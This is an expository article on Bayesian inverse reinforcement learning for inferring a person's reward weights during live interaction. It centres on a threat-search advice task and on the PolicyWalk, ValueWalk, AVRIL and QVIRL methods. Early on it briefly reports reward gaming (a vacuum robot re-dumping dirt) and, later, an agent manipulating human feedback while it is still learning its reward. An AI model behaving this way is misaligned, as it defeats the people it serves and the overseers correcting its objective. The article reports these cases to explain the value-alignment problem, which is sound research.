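# Inferring a person's reward function from their choices during live interaction: Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

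## The problem and the example used throughout

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action, with higher numbers meaning better for the person or agent whose reward it is. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting from a known reward function and searching for behaviour that scores well under it. Bayesian IRL produces a probability distribution over possible reward functions instead of a single answer, and updates it as more behaviour is observed. The behaviour can come from recordings or from live interaction, in which an AI agent and a person work on something together. In live interaction, each choice the person makes is new evidence about what they value, and the agent has to use it while the work continues.

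### Why an agent would have to infer what a person values

The obvious alternative to inferring a reward function is to write it down, but people are bad at this. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot gets reward for each act of cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is to dump the dirt back out and clean it up again, indefinitely. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual remedy, which is to start with a simple proxy, watch the agent exploit it, refine the proxy and repeat.

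That may catch gross errors, but it helps less with deciding how much of one good thing to give up for another. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as an example of a task whose trade-offs are hard to write down exactly. Most drivers want to arrive soon and also keep their distance from other cars, but few could state exactly how much of one they would give up for the other. This trade-off also differs between people, so a designer can't choose one that is right for every user. For this reason, *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) separates a person's own reward function from the "designer-set" one.

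Choosing usually means giving up one thing to get another, so a person's choices are evidence of how much they value each relative to the other. Someone who takes a ten-minute detour to avoid a slightly dangerous junction reveals something about how much they value ten minutes relative to safety. This inference is reliable only to the extent that they knew their options and were trying to get what they value.

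### The terms

The standard model of choice over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states, which are the situations that can arise; actions; transition probabilities, which say how likely each next state is given the present state and the action; a reward function; and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward that someone following it can expect:

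V = E[R(s₁) + γR(s₂) + γ²R(s₃) + …]

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the person passes through, and E means the average over the possible random outcomes. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1 today. An action also has a value, which is the total discounted reward the person can expect if they take it now and choose as well as possible afterwards.

An inverse reinforcement learning problem is a Markov decision process with the reward function missing, plus a record of what somebody did in it. Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 paper, *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, uses Stuart Russell's 1998 statement of the problem. The observer has a model of the environment and measurements of someone's behaviour over time and of what they could sense, and must determine the reward function that the behaviour is optimising. Ramachandran and Amir add that a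 typical problem contains too little information to identify a single reward function, so they want a probability distribution over reward functions.

The observer computes a probability distribution over reward functions from a prior and a likelihood. The prior is the observer's distribution before taking the person's choice into account. The likelihood is the probability that a person with a given reward function would have made that choice. The observer multiplies the two for every candidate reward function and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This gives the posterior, the distribution after taking the choice into account. For example, suppose there are two candidate reward functions, A and B, which the observer initially considers equally probable. If a person with A would make the observed choice three times as often as a person with B, the posterior gives A a probability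 of 3/4 and B a probability of 1/4. The observer has to choose a model of how people make choices to get the likelihood, and most of the difficulties in the subject start with that decision.

### Two things to do with an inferred reward

Ramachandran and Amir distinguish two tasks for IRL, reward learning and apprenticeship learning. In reward learning, the aim is to estimate the reward function as accurately as possible because it is of interest in itself. Their examples include models of how animals and people learn, and a poker program that plays better against a flawed human opponent by estimating how much that opponent values money and particular hands. In apprenticeship learning, the observer uses an expert's actions to decide how to act. It could copy the expert's policy directly, but Ramachandran and Amir argue that the reward function is usually a more compact and transferable description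 of the task. If the environment changes, a copied policy may no longer fit, but an observer that knows the reward function can compute a new one.

The distinction dates back to the first algorithms. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) named both purposes: acquiring skilled behaviour and finding out what a natural system is optimising. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) call them the direct and indirect views of the problem in their survey, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*.

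When the agent works alongside the person, the same distinction separates two ways of using the inferred reward. In performance estimation, a term from *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), the agent uses the reward to judge how good its advice or policy is for that person, but continues to pursue its own objective. In adoption, the agent takes the person's inferred reward as its objective.

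Performance estimation is the counterpart of reward learning in live interaction. The agent estimates how well it has served the person and uses that estimate to predict what the person will do next, which can change its plans. The poker program similarly uses the opponent's reward to play against the opponent, without adopting that reward as its own. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives further cases in which an agent infers a reward without sharing it. A network defender wants to know an attacker's goal in order to block it. A car at a crossing needs to know where a pedestrian is heading and must yield, but it still has its own destination.

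Adoption is the live counterpart of apprenticeship learning. Its formal version is the assistance game, which *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines as a game in which a human and an assistant act to optimise one shared reward function. The assistant must infer that function during the interaction. The adopted reward has to depend on the person's outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that learns from a person's mornings that the person wants coffee should want the person to have coffee, rather than want coffee for itself.

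### The search mission

Bhat, Lyons, Shi and Yang built a task in which an AI agent has to learn only one number about a person. The person searches a series of sites in a town for threats. Before each search, a drone scans the site and reports a probability that a threat is inside. The agent then advises the person either to use an armoured robot for protection or to go in without it. A person who meets a threat without protection gets hurt. Using the robot prevents the injury but takes time, and the team is supposed to finish quickly and stay in good health.

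The person makes the final decision. In most earlier work on value alignment, by contrast, a robot did the job while a person supervised or demonstrated, as Bhat and Shi (2023) note in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*. The agent can still help because it has prior information, which the person lacks, about threats across all the sites.

The person's reward at a site is

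R = −w × (health cost) − (1 − w) × (time cost)

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on health and 1 − w is the weight on time. These are the reward weights. The agent has a reward of the same form with its own w. Bhat and Shi stress that neither of the two is the "true" one. The person has a view about how to trade health against time, the agent's designers gave it another, and the task does not settle who is right.

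In the simulation version an unprotected encounter with a threat costs 10 in health and deploying the armoured robot costs 10 in time; every other cost is zero. So using the armoured robot always costs the person 10(1 − w). Going in without it costs 10w if there is a threat and nothing if there is none, which comes to 10wp on average when the probability of a threat is p. The armoured robot is the better choice when wp is larger than 1 − w, or equivalently when

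w > 1 / (1 + p)

At a site with p = 0.7, the dividing line for w is about 0.59, so the armoured robot is the better choice for a person with w = 0.8 but not for one with w = 0.55. An agent that sees the person's choice therefore has some evidence about whether their w is above or below 0.59. A person with w below 0.5 has no reason to use the armoured robot, however probable the threat.

The version that people played has the same structure with different units. An unprotected encounter removes 5 points of health, deployment takes about 15 seconds, and the participant has 25 minutes to get through 40 sites.

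People do not weigh up every piece of advice. Trust, t, is the probability that the person follows the advice without weighing it. In the model that Bhat and colleagues use, t tends to rise after advice that turned out at least as well as the alternative would have, judged by the person's own reward, and to fall after advice that turned out worse. Suppose the agent recommended the armoured robot and there was a threat inside. A person with w = 0.7 loses 3 by following the advice and would have lost 7 with the alternative, while for a person with w = 0.3 these losses are reversed. An agent with no information about the person's w cannot tell which of these has happened.

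### The three agents

The agent in this task needs reward weights to judge whether its last recommendation was a success for the person, update its estimate of their trust, predict what they will do next, and choose what to recommend. Bhat and colleagues define three agents that differ in whose weights they use for each purpose.

| Agent | Weights for judging advice, estimating trust and predicting the person's choices | Weights for choosing what to recommend |
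|---|---|---|
| Non-learner | Its own; it assumes the person shares them | Its own |
| Non-adaptive learner | The person's, as inferred so far | Its own |
| Adaptive learner | The person's, as inferred so far | The person's, as inferred so far |

The non-adaptive learner only does performance estimation. The adaptive learner also adopts the inferred reward. The non-learner infers nothing and serves as the comparison case.

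Bhat and colleagues expected the non-learner and the non-adaptive learner to give different advice, even though both recommend according to the agent's own weights, because each plans around its own prediction of how the person will react. For example, if the agent's own w is 0.5 and a site has p = 0.7, the non-learner predicts that a person who thinks the matter over will lean towards going in unprotected, which its own weights also favour. A non-adaptive learner that has inferred a w of 0.8 for the person predicts that the same person will lean towards the armoured robot, and will lose some trust in an adviser who keeps recommending against it.

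### What changes when the inference is live

Mao and colleagues describe classical IRL as a setting in which the learner passively observes an expert's demonstrations and cannot interact with the expert. Ramachandran and Amir formalize this by assuming that the expert follows a stationary policy, one that does not change over time or in response to earlier events. This assumption lets them treat each recorded action as a separate piece of evidence.

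A live agent has much less data. Someone working from recordings can often collect more, but a mission of 40 sites yields only 40 yes-or-no choices, and an estimate that becomes good at site 38 is of little use. With so little data, the prior strongly affects the estimate, so Bhat and Shi ran their experiments with both a uniform prior and one built from the choices of earlier participants.

The agent also influences the evidence it learns from. Mao and colleagues imagine a robot that opens doors for a person in a maze. The person can only walk where the robot has let them, so their path reflects the robot's guesses as well as their own destination. In the search mission, the agent's advice has a similar effect. A person who takes the armoured robot may care a great deal about health, or may simply have followed the advice, and the agent has to allow for both. Armstrong and colleagues raise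 the more worrying possibility that an agent maximising a reward function while still learning it can gain by influencing the human's feedback.

The person's behaviour may also change during the interaction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that someone who knows the robot is learning may do better to accept a worse result now to teach it more. An observer who assumes the person is simply being efficient will misread this behaviour. People also learn as they act. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that the work it reviews on modelling people's mistakes assumed that the human policy was fixed over time, and that the closest exception is a study of a person learning to play a gambling game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the preference itself to change between rounds.

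Finally, the agent must act before it is sure what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model apprenticeship as a learning phase followed by a deployment phase in which the robot works alone. A live agent has no separate learning phase, so it must make a recommendation at the first site using only its prior. Jiang and Singh study this difficulty in an agent that acts for a person through a sequence of tasks. Whenever the agent surprises the person by doing worse than they would have done, it receives a demonstration of what they wanted. It aims to keep the number of such surprises low.

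*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) points out a compensating advantage of learning on the job, which is that the assistant can reduce the uncertainty that affects its decisions. Suppose the assistant has narrowed a person's w to between 0.8 and 0.9. At a site with p = 0.7, both ends of that range favour the armoured robot, so the assistant doesn't need a more precise estimate. At a site with p = 0.2, the remaining uncertainty matters because the dividing line, at about 0.83, falls inside the range.

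## From observed choices to a probability distribution over rewards

To compute the likelihood, Ramachandran and Amir need to predict what a person with a given reward function would do.

### The likelihood of a choice

The prediction depends on the value of each available action. For a person with reward function R, the value of action a in state s is

Q*(s, a, R) = R(s) + γ E[V*(s′, R)]

Here s′ is the next state and V* is the value of following the best policy from s′. Ramachandran and Amir let the reward depend only on the state, because behaviour usually carries little information about the value of individual actions and a more flexible reward would overfit. In the search mission the reward also depends on the action, since deploying the armoured robot takes time, but the method works the same way.

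The higher Q* is for an action, the more likely the person is to take it. The model of this is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

P(a | s, R) = exp(κ Q*(s, a, R)) / Z(s, R)

Z(s, R), the sum of exp(κ Q*) over all actions available in s, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality coefficient κ sets how reliably the person picks the better action, and at κ = 0 they choose at random.

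Suppose a site in the search mission has a threat probability of 0.7 and the person ignores the agent's advice. If their w is 0.8, their reward is −2 if they use the armoured robot and −5.6 on average if they go in without it. With κ = 1, they use the robot 97% of the time. For a person with w = 0.55, the rewards are −4.5 and −3.85, and they use it 34% of the time. Seeing someone use the robot therefore favours 0.8 over 0.55 by a factor of about 2.8. If the observer assumes a less reliable person, with κ = 0.1, the two probabilities are 59% and 48% and the factor drops to 1.2, so the observer learns less from each choice.

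Ramachandran and Amir write Z as a constant. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) writes it as the sum over actions, which shows that Z changes with R. For example, adding 1 to the reward of every state raises every Q* by 1/(1 − γ) but leaves the person's choices the same. Because exp(κ Q*) also rises, an observer who treated Z as a constant would favour the larger rewards for no reason.

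The model is also slightly inconsistent because it assumes the person may make a mistake now, but Q* values each action as if they will make none later. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) instead uses the value of the person's own imperfect policy.

### From single choices to a posterior

Ramachandran and Amir make two assumptions that real people can violate. They assume the person is trying to maximise total reward according to R, and isn't, for example, taking random actions to explore. They also assume the person's policy is stationary.

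Because a stationary policy makes each choice depend only on the current state and R, the observer can multiply the likelihoods of the separate choices:

P(choices | R) = P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × P(aₖ | sₖ, R)

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(R | choices) ∝ P(choices | R) × P(R)

where P(R) is the prior and ∝ means "proportional to". Because the likelihood is a product, an agent can process choices one at a time, using the posterior after ten choices as the prior for the eleventh. The observer doesn't need to see the person's whole policy, and a few mistakes don't rule out the true reward function, since every action has some probability under every candidate.

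Ramachandran and Amir use a small MDP with four states, s₀ to s₃, and two actions, a₁ and a₂, to show why inference should return a distribution over rewards. The expert's policy is to take a₁ in every state. In s₁, a₁ leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to s₂ and s₃ with probability 0.3 each. All other transitions are deterministic. A high reward at s₁ explains the policy, since the expert keeps trying to return there. A high reward at s₂ or at s₃ is also a reasonable explanation, because passing through s₁ gives a chance of reaching either state. An algorithm that returned only one of these three rewards would leave out the other two, which would matter if the environment changed so that s₁ no longer led to s₂, because the three rewards would then call for different behaviour.

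### Choosing a prior

When the observer has no other information, Ramachandran and Amir treat the reward of each state as an independent draw from the same distribution. They choose the distribution based on the type of problem.

- A uniform prior makes every reward between −Rmax and Rmax equally likely. For an observer who doesn't want to set Rmax, they suggest giving equal weight to every real number. That cannot work if the likelihood includes the full Z, at least in a task that never ends: adding any constant to all the rewards leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the posterior spreads out without limit.
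- Gaussian and Laplacian priors both peak at zero. They suit problems where most states have negligible rewards. The Laplacian has a sharper peak and heavier tails, so it fits a problem where a few states matter a lot and the rest hardly at all.
- A Beta prior, with peaks at the lowest and highest rewards, is meant for planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and most states have low ones. The density in the paper is symmetric, though, so it makes high rewards as common as low ones. Making goals rare would take a lopsided version.
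- An Ising prior, which comes from the physics of magnets, drops the independence assumption and links the rewards of neighbouring states.

Ramachandran and Amir tested the Ising prior on simulated adventure games, in which a player explores a dungeon for treasure. A state records the player's position and facts such as whether they have a key and whether a door is locked. Two states that differ in only one of these facts often have similar rewards. Once the player has the treasure, for example, it no longer matters whether the door is locked. The prior is

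P(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s))

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states, J sets how strongly neighbours affect each other and H shifts all rewards up or down. With a negative J, neighbours tend to have similar rewards. The Ising prior recovered the true rewards significantly better than the uniform and Gaussian priors did.

In the search mission, the agent needs a prior over w alone. Even a uniform prior on w implies that half of all people have w below 0.5 and so never have a reason to use the armoured robot. To build their informed prior, Bhat and Shi started from a uniform prior, ran the inference on data from an earlier experiment, and averaged the results.

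### Reducing the posterior to one estimate

An agent often needs a single estimate, and the best one depends on which errors matter. The posterior mean minimises the expected squared error, so it suits cases where large errors are especially bad. The median minimises the expected absolute error. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the most probable value. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's original 2000 algorithm amounts to a MAP estimate with a Laplacian prior, provided that the expert's policy is optimal and the observer knows all of it.

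The MAP estimate can mislead when the posterior has several peaks, which Ramachandran and Amir describe as typical in IRL. For example, a posterior over w might have two flat peaks, a broad one between 0.3 and 0.5 that holds 80% of the probability and a narrow one between 0.90 and 0.92 that holds the other 20%. The narrow peak is taller, so the MAP estimate lies above 0.9, even though w is probably below 0.5. At a site with a threat probability of 0.7, an agent using this estimate would recommend the armoured robot to someone who probably has no use for it.

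The median in this example is about 0.43. The mean is 0.50, just outside the broad peak, in a range that almost certainly doesn't contain w. So the mean can also describe the person poorly, though Ramachandran and Amir prove that it is the right summary for planning. Both Bhat and colleagues and Bhat and Shi use the mean as their estimate of w.

Any single estimate also discards information about how the rewards depend on each other. Bajgar and colleagues give the example of an expert who walks to a corner of a 3×3 grid, where the task ends. The corner might have a positive reward, or the expert might be escaping from squares with negative ones. The corner's reward can therefore be negative only if other rewards are negative too, and a list of nine separate averages doesn't show this.

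### PolicyWalk

Computing the posterior is hard because there are many candidate reward functions, and each one requires solving an MDP to find the Q* that its likelihood depends on. With only 10 possible reward levels per state, a problem with 16 states has 10¹⁶ candidates.

Ramachandran and Amir deal with the first problem by sampling. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a family of methods that take a random walk through the candidates, arranged so that the walk spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The average of the visited points then approximates the posterior mean. Their version, PolicyWalk, also reduces the cost per candidate. It works on a grid of reward vectors, each listing one reward per state:

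1. Pick a random reward vector R on the grid and compute its optimal policy π.
2. Pick a neighbouring vector R̃ at random.
3. Compute the value of every action under R̃, assuming that the person continues with the old policy π.
4. If no action beats the one that π prescribes, π is still optimal for R̃. If some action does, update π, starting the computation from the old policy.
5. Move to R̃ if its posterior probability is at least as high as that of R. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise stay at R.
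6. Repeat from step 2.

A candidate half as probable as the current one gets accepted half the time. Steps 3 and 4 save computation. For a fixed policy, the values are a linear function of the rewards, so they are easy to recompute. Neighbouring reward vectors usually have the same or nearly the same optimal policy, so updating the policy takes only a few iterations.

Ramachandran and Amir also proved that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps needed grows only with the square of the number of states N. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. They say this is hardly a restriction, since scaling the rewards back up afterwards doesn't change the optimal policy. But shrinking the rewards with κ fixed also makes the modelled person choose more randomly, and if κ rises to compensate, the bound in the proof grows exponentially with N. The theorem therefore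 gives little assurance for large problems where people choose reliably.

They generated random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and simulated two kinds of imperfect expert. One had not quite finished learning the task, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Bayesian IRL recovered the rewards substantially better than Ng and Russell's algorithm and produced better policies. The experts were programs with fairly mild faults, so the result supports the claim that the method tolerates some error but doesn't test the model on people.

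PolicyWalk reduces the amount of planning but doesn't eliminate it, which becomes a serious problem in larger environments. Chan and van der Schaar point out that when only a deep neural network can find the values, one solution can take hours, and the sampler needs thousands of them. Even small problems take a noticeable amount of time. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) uses the 2007 likelihood to sort demonstrations from several experts by reward function. Each likelihood calculation involves 100 rounds of planning, and a full run on a 10×10 grid with 20 demonstrations took 134 seconds. Splitting a shorter run across eight processes made it 4.8 times faster, but it then sorted the demonstrations little better than chance, because the step that combined the results kept splitting one group into several.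 Katupilla and Lakshminath think that step can be fixed.

### Sampling values instead of rewards

Going from rewards to values requires planning, but going from values to rewards takes one line of arithmetic:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[max Q*(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. If an action has value 8 and leads to a state where the best action has value 6, then with γ = 0.9 its reward must be 8 − 5.4 = 2.6.

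ValueWalk, the method in Bajgar and colleagues' 2024 paper, therefore proposes a set of Q* values and uses the equation to compute the rewards they imply. It evaluates the prior on those rewards and the likelihood on the values, then accepts or rejects the proposal. When the environment is known, a correction factor accounts for the change from rewards to values. The calculation is also smooth enough to give a gradient, the direction in which the posterior rises fastest, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This form of MCMC takes long steps and still lands on plausible candidates.

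Bajgar and colleagues compared speeds on three grid worlds. They also ran PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian steps to separate the effects of the two improvements. The table gives seconds per effective sample, the time needed to get as much information as one independent draw. Successive points in a random walk resemble each other, so one effective sample usually takes many steps.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
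|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian steps | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At 144 states, ValueWalk is about 320 times faster than the original PolicyWalk. Better steps make it about 13 times faster, and avoiding the planning multiplies that by about 24. On the smallest grid, statistical tests found no significant difference between the two methods' posteriors, so the speedup apparently didn't reduce accuracy.

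ValueWalk also works when states are continuous, as in balancing a pole on a cart or landing a simulated spacecraft. But it is slow on these tasks, taking 2 to 19 hours for each.

### Fitting an approximate posterior

Variational methods choose a simple family of distributions, such as normal distributions, and adjust its parameters until the result is as close as possible to the true posterior. This replaces sampling with optimisation, which is usually much faster, but the result can only take shapes that the family allows.

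Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL, trains two neural networks together. One outputs a mean and a variance for the reward, and the other outputs Q-values. The training objective is higher when the Q-values make the observed actions likely, and lower when the reward distribution is far from the prior. A third term, weighted by λ, encourages the two networks to agree by favouring Q-values whose implied rewards are probable under the reward distribution. AVRIL does no planning during training and doesn't need to know how the environment works.

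They applied it to intensive-care records, to predict whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator and whether they would also give antibiotics. They report that it was the most accurate of the methods they tested. In healthy patients, the inferred reward for ventilation rose as blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense. The doctors' true reward function is unknown, so the accuracy figures measure only how well the method predicts their actions.

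AVRIL does badly where it can be compared with the true posterior. It learns only one set of Q-values, with no uncertainty about them, and ties the rewards to that set, so its distribution over rewards is too narrow. In the 3×3 grid, Bajgar and colleagues found that AVRIL assigned extremely low probability to the true rewards of both the goal and a dangerous square. The expert had never entered the dangerous square, so AVRIL's reward estimate for it was no lower than for most other squares. A version that used knowledge of the environment fixed the fault with the dangerous square.

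*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, August 2026) describes QVIRL, a method that learns a distribution over Q-values, including the correlations between them. The reward distribution follows from the same equation that ValueWalk uses. That equation contains a maximum, and the maximum of several normal variables isn't normal, so QVIRL approximates it with a normal distribution, taking the actions two at a time. It also approximates the likelihood.

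The paper compares the methods on 100 random 8×8 grids, with five short demonstrations on each and ValueWalk's samples as the reference. Each method gave a 90% interval for the reward of each state, which should contain the true reward about 90% of the time. ValueWalk's intervals did so 89% of the time, QVIRL's 90% and AVRIL's 52%. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100, the policies based on the mean reward scored 75 for ValueWalk, 71 for QVIRL and −22 for AVRIL.

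This comparison comes from the QVIRL paper, but AVRIL received some help, including knowledge of the environment and a value of λ tuned on separate grids. AVRIL is very sensitive to λ. In a smaller test, λ = 0.5 removed almost all the uncertainty, while λ = 0.1 essentially returned the prior. A more important limit is that the simulated experts followed the Boltzmann-rational model with the same κ that QVIRL assumed, and the prior matched the distribution that generated the rewards. The test therefore shows that QVIRL computes the posterior accurately when the model is right.

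QVIRL can also learn from raw screen images. On the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders, it scored 19.7 and 701, close to the 20.0 and 740 scored by IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no posterior.

### What can run between two human choices

A participant in the search mission has about 37 seconds per site. ValueWalk could produce 100 effective samples in about 20 seconds on the 9-state grid, but would need 77 seconds on the 144-state grid. AVRIL took 43 seconds on the 9-state grid and 1 to 5 minutes on the continuous control tasks. QVIRL took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core for every task except the Atari games, which took 90 minutes to 7 hours on a graphics processor. These times come from different machines and tasks, so they give only a rough ranking. As tested, only ValueWalk on very small problems would finish a fresh run in the 37 seconds between choices. Otherwise,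 these methods suit slower interactions, or inference between sessions.

The search mission doesn't need any of them. Its only unknown is w, so an agent can list 101 values from 0 to 1 and compute the likelihood of the latest choice for each. Bhat and colleagues also replace Q* with the expected reward at the current site, so there is no MDP to solve for each value of w, and the whole update takes a tiny fraction of a second. The agent plans ahead when it chooses what to recommend, but that is a separate calculation.

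Using only the current site is exact if the person's choice there has no effect on later sites, because the future then adds the same amount to the value of both actions and cancels out of the choice probabilities. This holds in the simulation, where each site has its own threat and costs. Using only the current site is less accurate for participants with a 25-minute limit, since someone running late may skip the armoured robot for reasons that have little to do with their w.

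A grid can also work when choices do have later consequences. The agent can solve the MDP for every candidate reward function before the session starts and store the Q* values. Each new choice then requires only one multiplication per candidate, as long as the environment doesn't change in a way the stored solutions don't cover.

A grid becomes impractical as the number of free weights grows. With 101 values for each, two free weights give about 10,000 combinations, three give about a million and four give about 100 million. So a grid is practical for up to about three free weights, or somewhat more with coarser spacing. The designer must also know in advance which components the reward has. A grid over w can show how someone trades health against time, but if they avoid the armoured robot because they find it unpleasant to work with, the agent will mistake that for a low weight on health.

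## Updating the estimate after each choice

Before each recommendation, the agent in the search mission updates its estimate of w by applying Bayes' rule to the person's latest choice. It then uses the resulting posterior as the prior for the next update.

### The recursion

Let bᵢ(w) be the probability that the agent gives to weight w just before site i. After the person chooses at that site, the agent computes

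bᵢ₊₁(w) ∝ P(choice at site i | w) × bᵢ(w)

and uses bᵢ₊₁ as its prior at the next site. Earlier choices affect later estimates only through bᵢ, so the agent doesn't have to go back to them. With a grid of 101 weights it stores 101 numbers, and the fortieth update takes no longer than the first.

Forty choices take up almost no memory, though, so the agent may as well keep them. It will need them if it later revises something the old likelihoods depended on, such as its estimate of how much the person trusted it at site 3.

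### The likelihood when the person receives advice

The Boltzmann-rational model predicts what a person would choose unaided, but in the search mission the person has just received a recommendation. Bhat and colleagues introduced the "bounded rationality disuse" model for this situation. With probability t, the person follows the advice without weighing it. Otherwise they ignore it and choose for themselves, and they pick the advised action with the Boltzmann probability q. With two options,

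q = 1 / (1 + exp(−κΔ))

where Δ is the expected reward of the advised action minus that of the other one, calculated with the person's own w.

The person can end up taking the advised action in two ways, by following the advice or by choosing the same thing independently:

P(accept) = t + (1 − t)q

They can reject the advice in only one way, which is to ignore it and then prefer the other action:

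P(reject) = (1 − t)(1 − q)

The two probabilities add up to 1. If t = 0, this is the ordinary Boltzmann model. If t = 1, the person accepts everything and the agent learns nothing about w.

The agent also has to estimate t, which Bhat and colleagues represent with a probability distribution that shifts as the advice turns out well or badly. Both formulas are linear in t, so the agent can replace t with the mean of that distribution, provided its uncertainty about t is independent of w.

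The "disuse" part of the name comes from an older model. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a similar mission, in which a robot advises a person whether to wear heavy protective gear, and compares two models of what people do when they don't follow the advice. In the disuse model, people act on their own judgement, which in the simulation meant wearing the gear with a probability equal to the danger level reported before the mission. In the reverse psychology model, they do the opposite of what the robot recommends.

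Neither version would let an agent infer reward weights from choices, because the probabilities are the same for every w. Under reverse psychology, for example, a person accepts with probability t and refuses with probability 1 − t, whether they care mostly about health or mostly about time. The inference is possible because the Boltzmann term q depends on w.

When trust was low, the reverse psychology model also had the side effect of making the simulated robot recommend the opposite of what it wanted the person to do. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022), Bhat, Lyons and colleagues used the model in an experiment with people and gave the robot an extra reward for gaining trust. In their 2023 paper, Bhat and colleagues argue that the new model makes this extra reward unnecessary as long as the person and the robot have the same values.

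### One update in numbers

This illustrative calculation uses the costs and κ = 1 from the simulation by Bhat and colleagues, but it doesn't come from any of these papers. Suppose the agent considers only four values of w (0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9), each with a prior probability of 0.25. The site has a threat probability of 0.7, the agent recommends the armoured robot, and t is 0.6.

Using the robot lowers the person's reward by 10(1 − w), and going in without it lowers the reward by 7w on average, so Δ = 17w − 10. For w = 0.5, Δ is −1.5, which gives q = 0.18. A person with this weight accepts the advice with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.67. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.168. Summing the same product over all four weights gives 0.805, so the posterior probability of w = 0.5 after an acceptance is 0.168 / 0.805 = 0.21.

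| w | Uses the robot unaided (q) | Accepts the advice | Rejects the advice | Posterior if accepted | Posterior if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.007 | 0.603 | 0.397 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.673 | 0.327 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.948 | 0.052 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.31 | 0.003 |

The prior mean is 0.60. An acceptance raises it to 0.65, and a rejection lowers it to 0.41.

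The agent assigns probability 0.805 to an acceptance and 0.195 to a rejection. The average of the two posterior means, weighted by these probabilities, equals the prior mean of 0.60. This must hold for any correct Bayesian update, since an agent that expected its estimate to rise should already have raised it. Checking this equality is a convenient way to test the code for bugs.

Suppose the person rejects this advice, then accepts the same advice at a second site with the same threat probability. The agent uses the last column of the table as the prior for the second update. If t is still 0.6, the mean rises only from 0.41 to 0.43. Reversing the order of the two choices would give the same final result, because the likelihoods multiply.

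### Why rejections are more informative than acceptances

The probability of an acceptance is between t and 1 whatever the person's weight, so a single acceptance can favour one weight over another by a factor of at most 1/t. With t = 0.6 the limit is 1.67, and the acceptance in the example favours a weight of 0.9 over 0.3 by a factor of 1.66. With t = 0.9 the limit is only 1.11, so a trusting person's agreement is weak evidence about what they value.

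Rejections have no such limit. The factor (1 − t) is the same for every w, so it cancels when the agent rescales the posterior, leaving only 1 − q. In the example, the rejection favours w = 0.3 over w = 0.9 by a factor of about 200. The agent doesn't need to know t to interpret a rejection correctly, as long as t is below 1. It does need t to interpret an acceptance, and if it underestimates t, it will treat each acceptance as stronger evidence than it is.

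The person would have to accept the same kind of advice 11 times at t = 0.6 to cancel out that one rejection. At t = 0.9, they would have to accept it 51 times, but the mission has only 40 sites.

Rejections become rarer as trust rises, so the agent learns less overall from a trusting person. This learning can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Four equally probable weights amount to 2 bits of uncertainty. In the example, a choice removes 0.66 bits on average if t = 0, but only 0.16 bits if t = 0.6.

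An agent that adopts the person's inferred weights learns less from each choice as its estimate improves, because it recommends what the person would have chosen anyway and the person accepts. This does no harm if the estimate is right, but if it is slightly wrong, the agent may not find out until it reaches a site where the error changes its advice.

As with unaided choices, a lower κ makes a rejection weaker evidence. With κ = 0.1 instead of 1, the rejection in the example would favour 0.3 over 0.9 by a factor of only 1.7. The simulated people had κ = 1, but real people may not, and an agent that sets κ too high will infer too much from a single rejection.

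### When the weight can change

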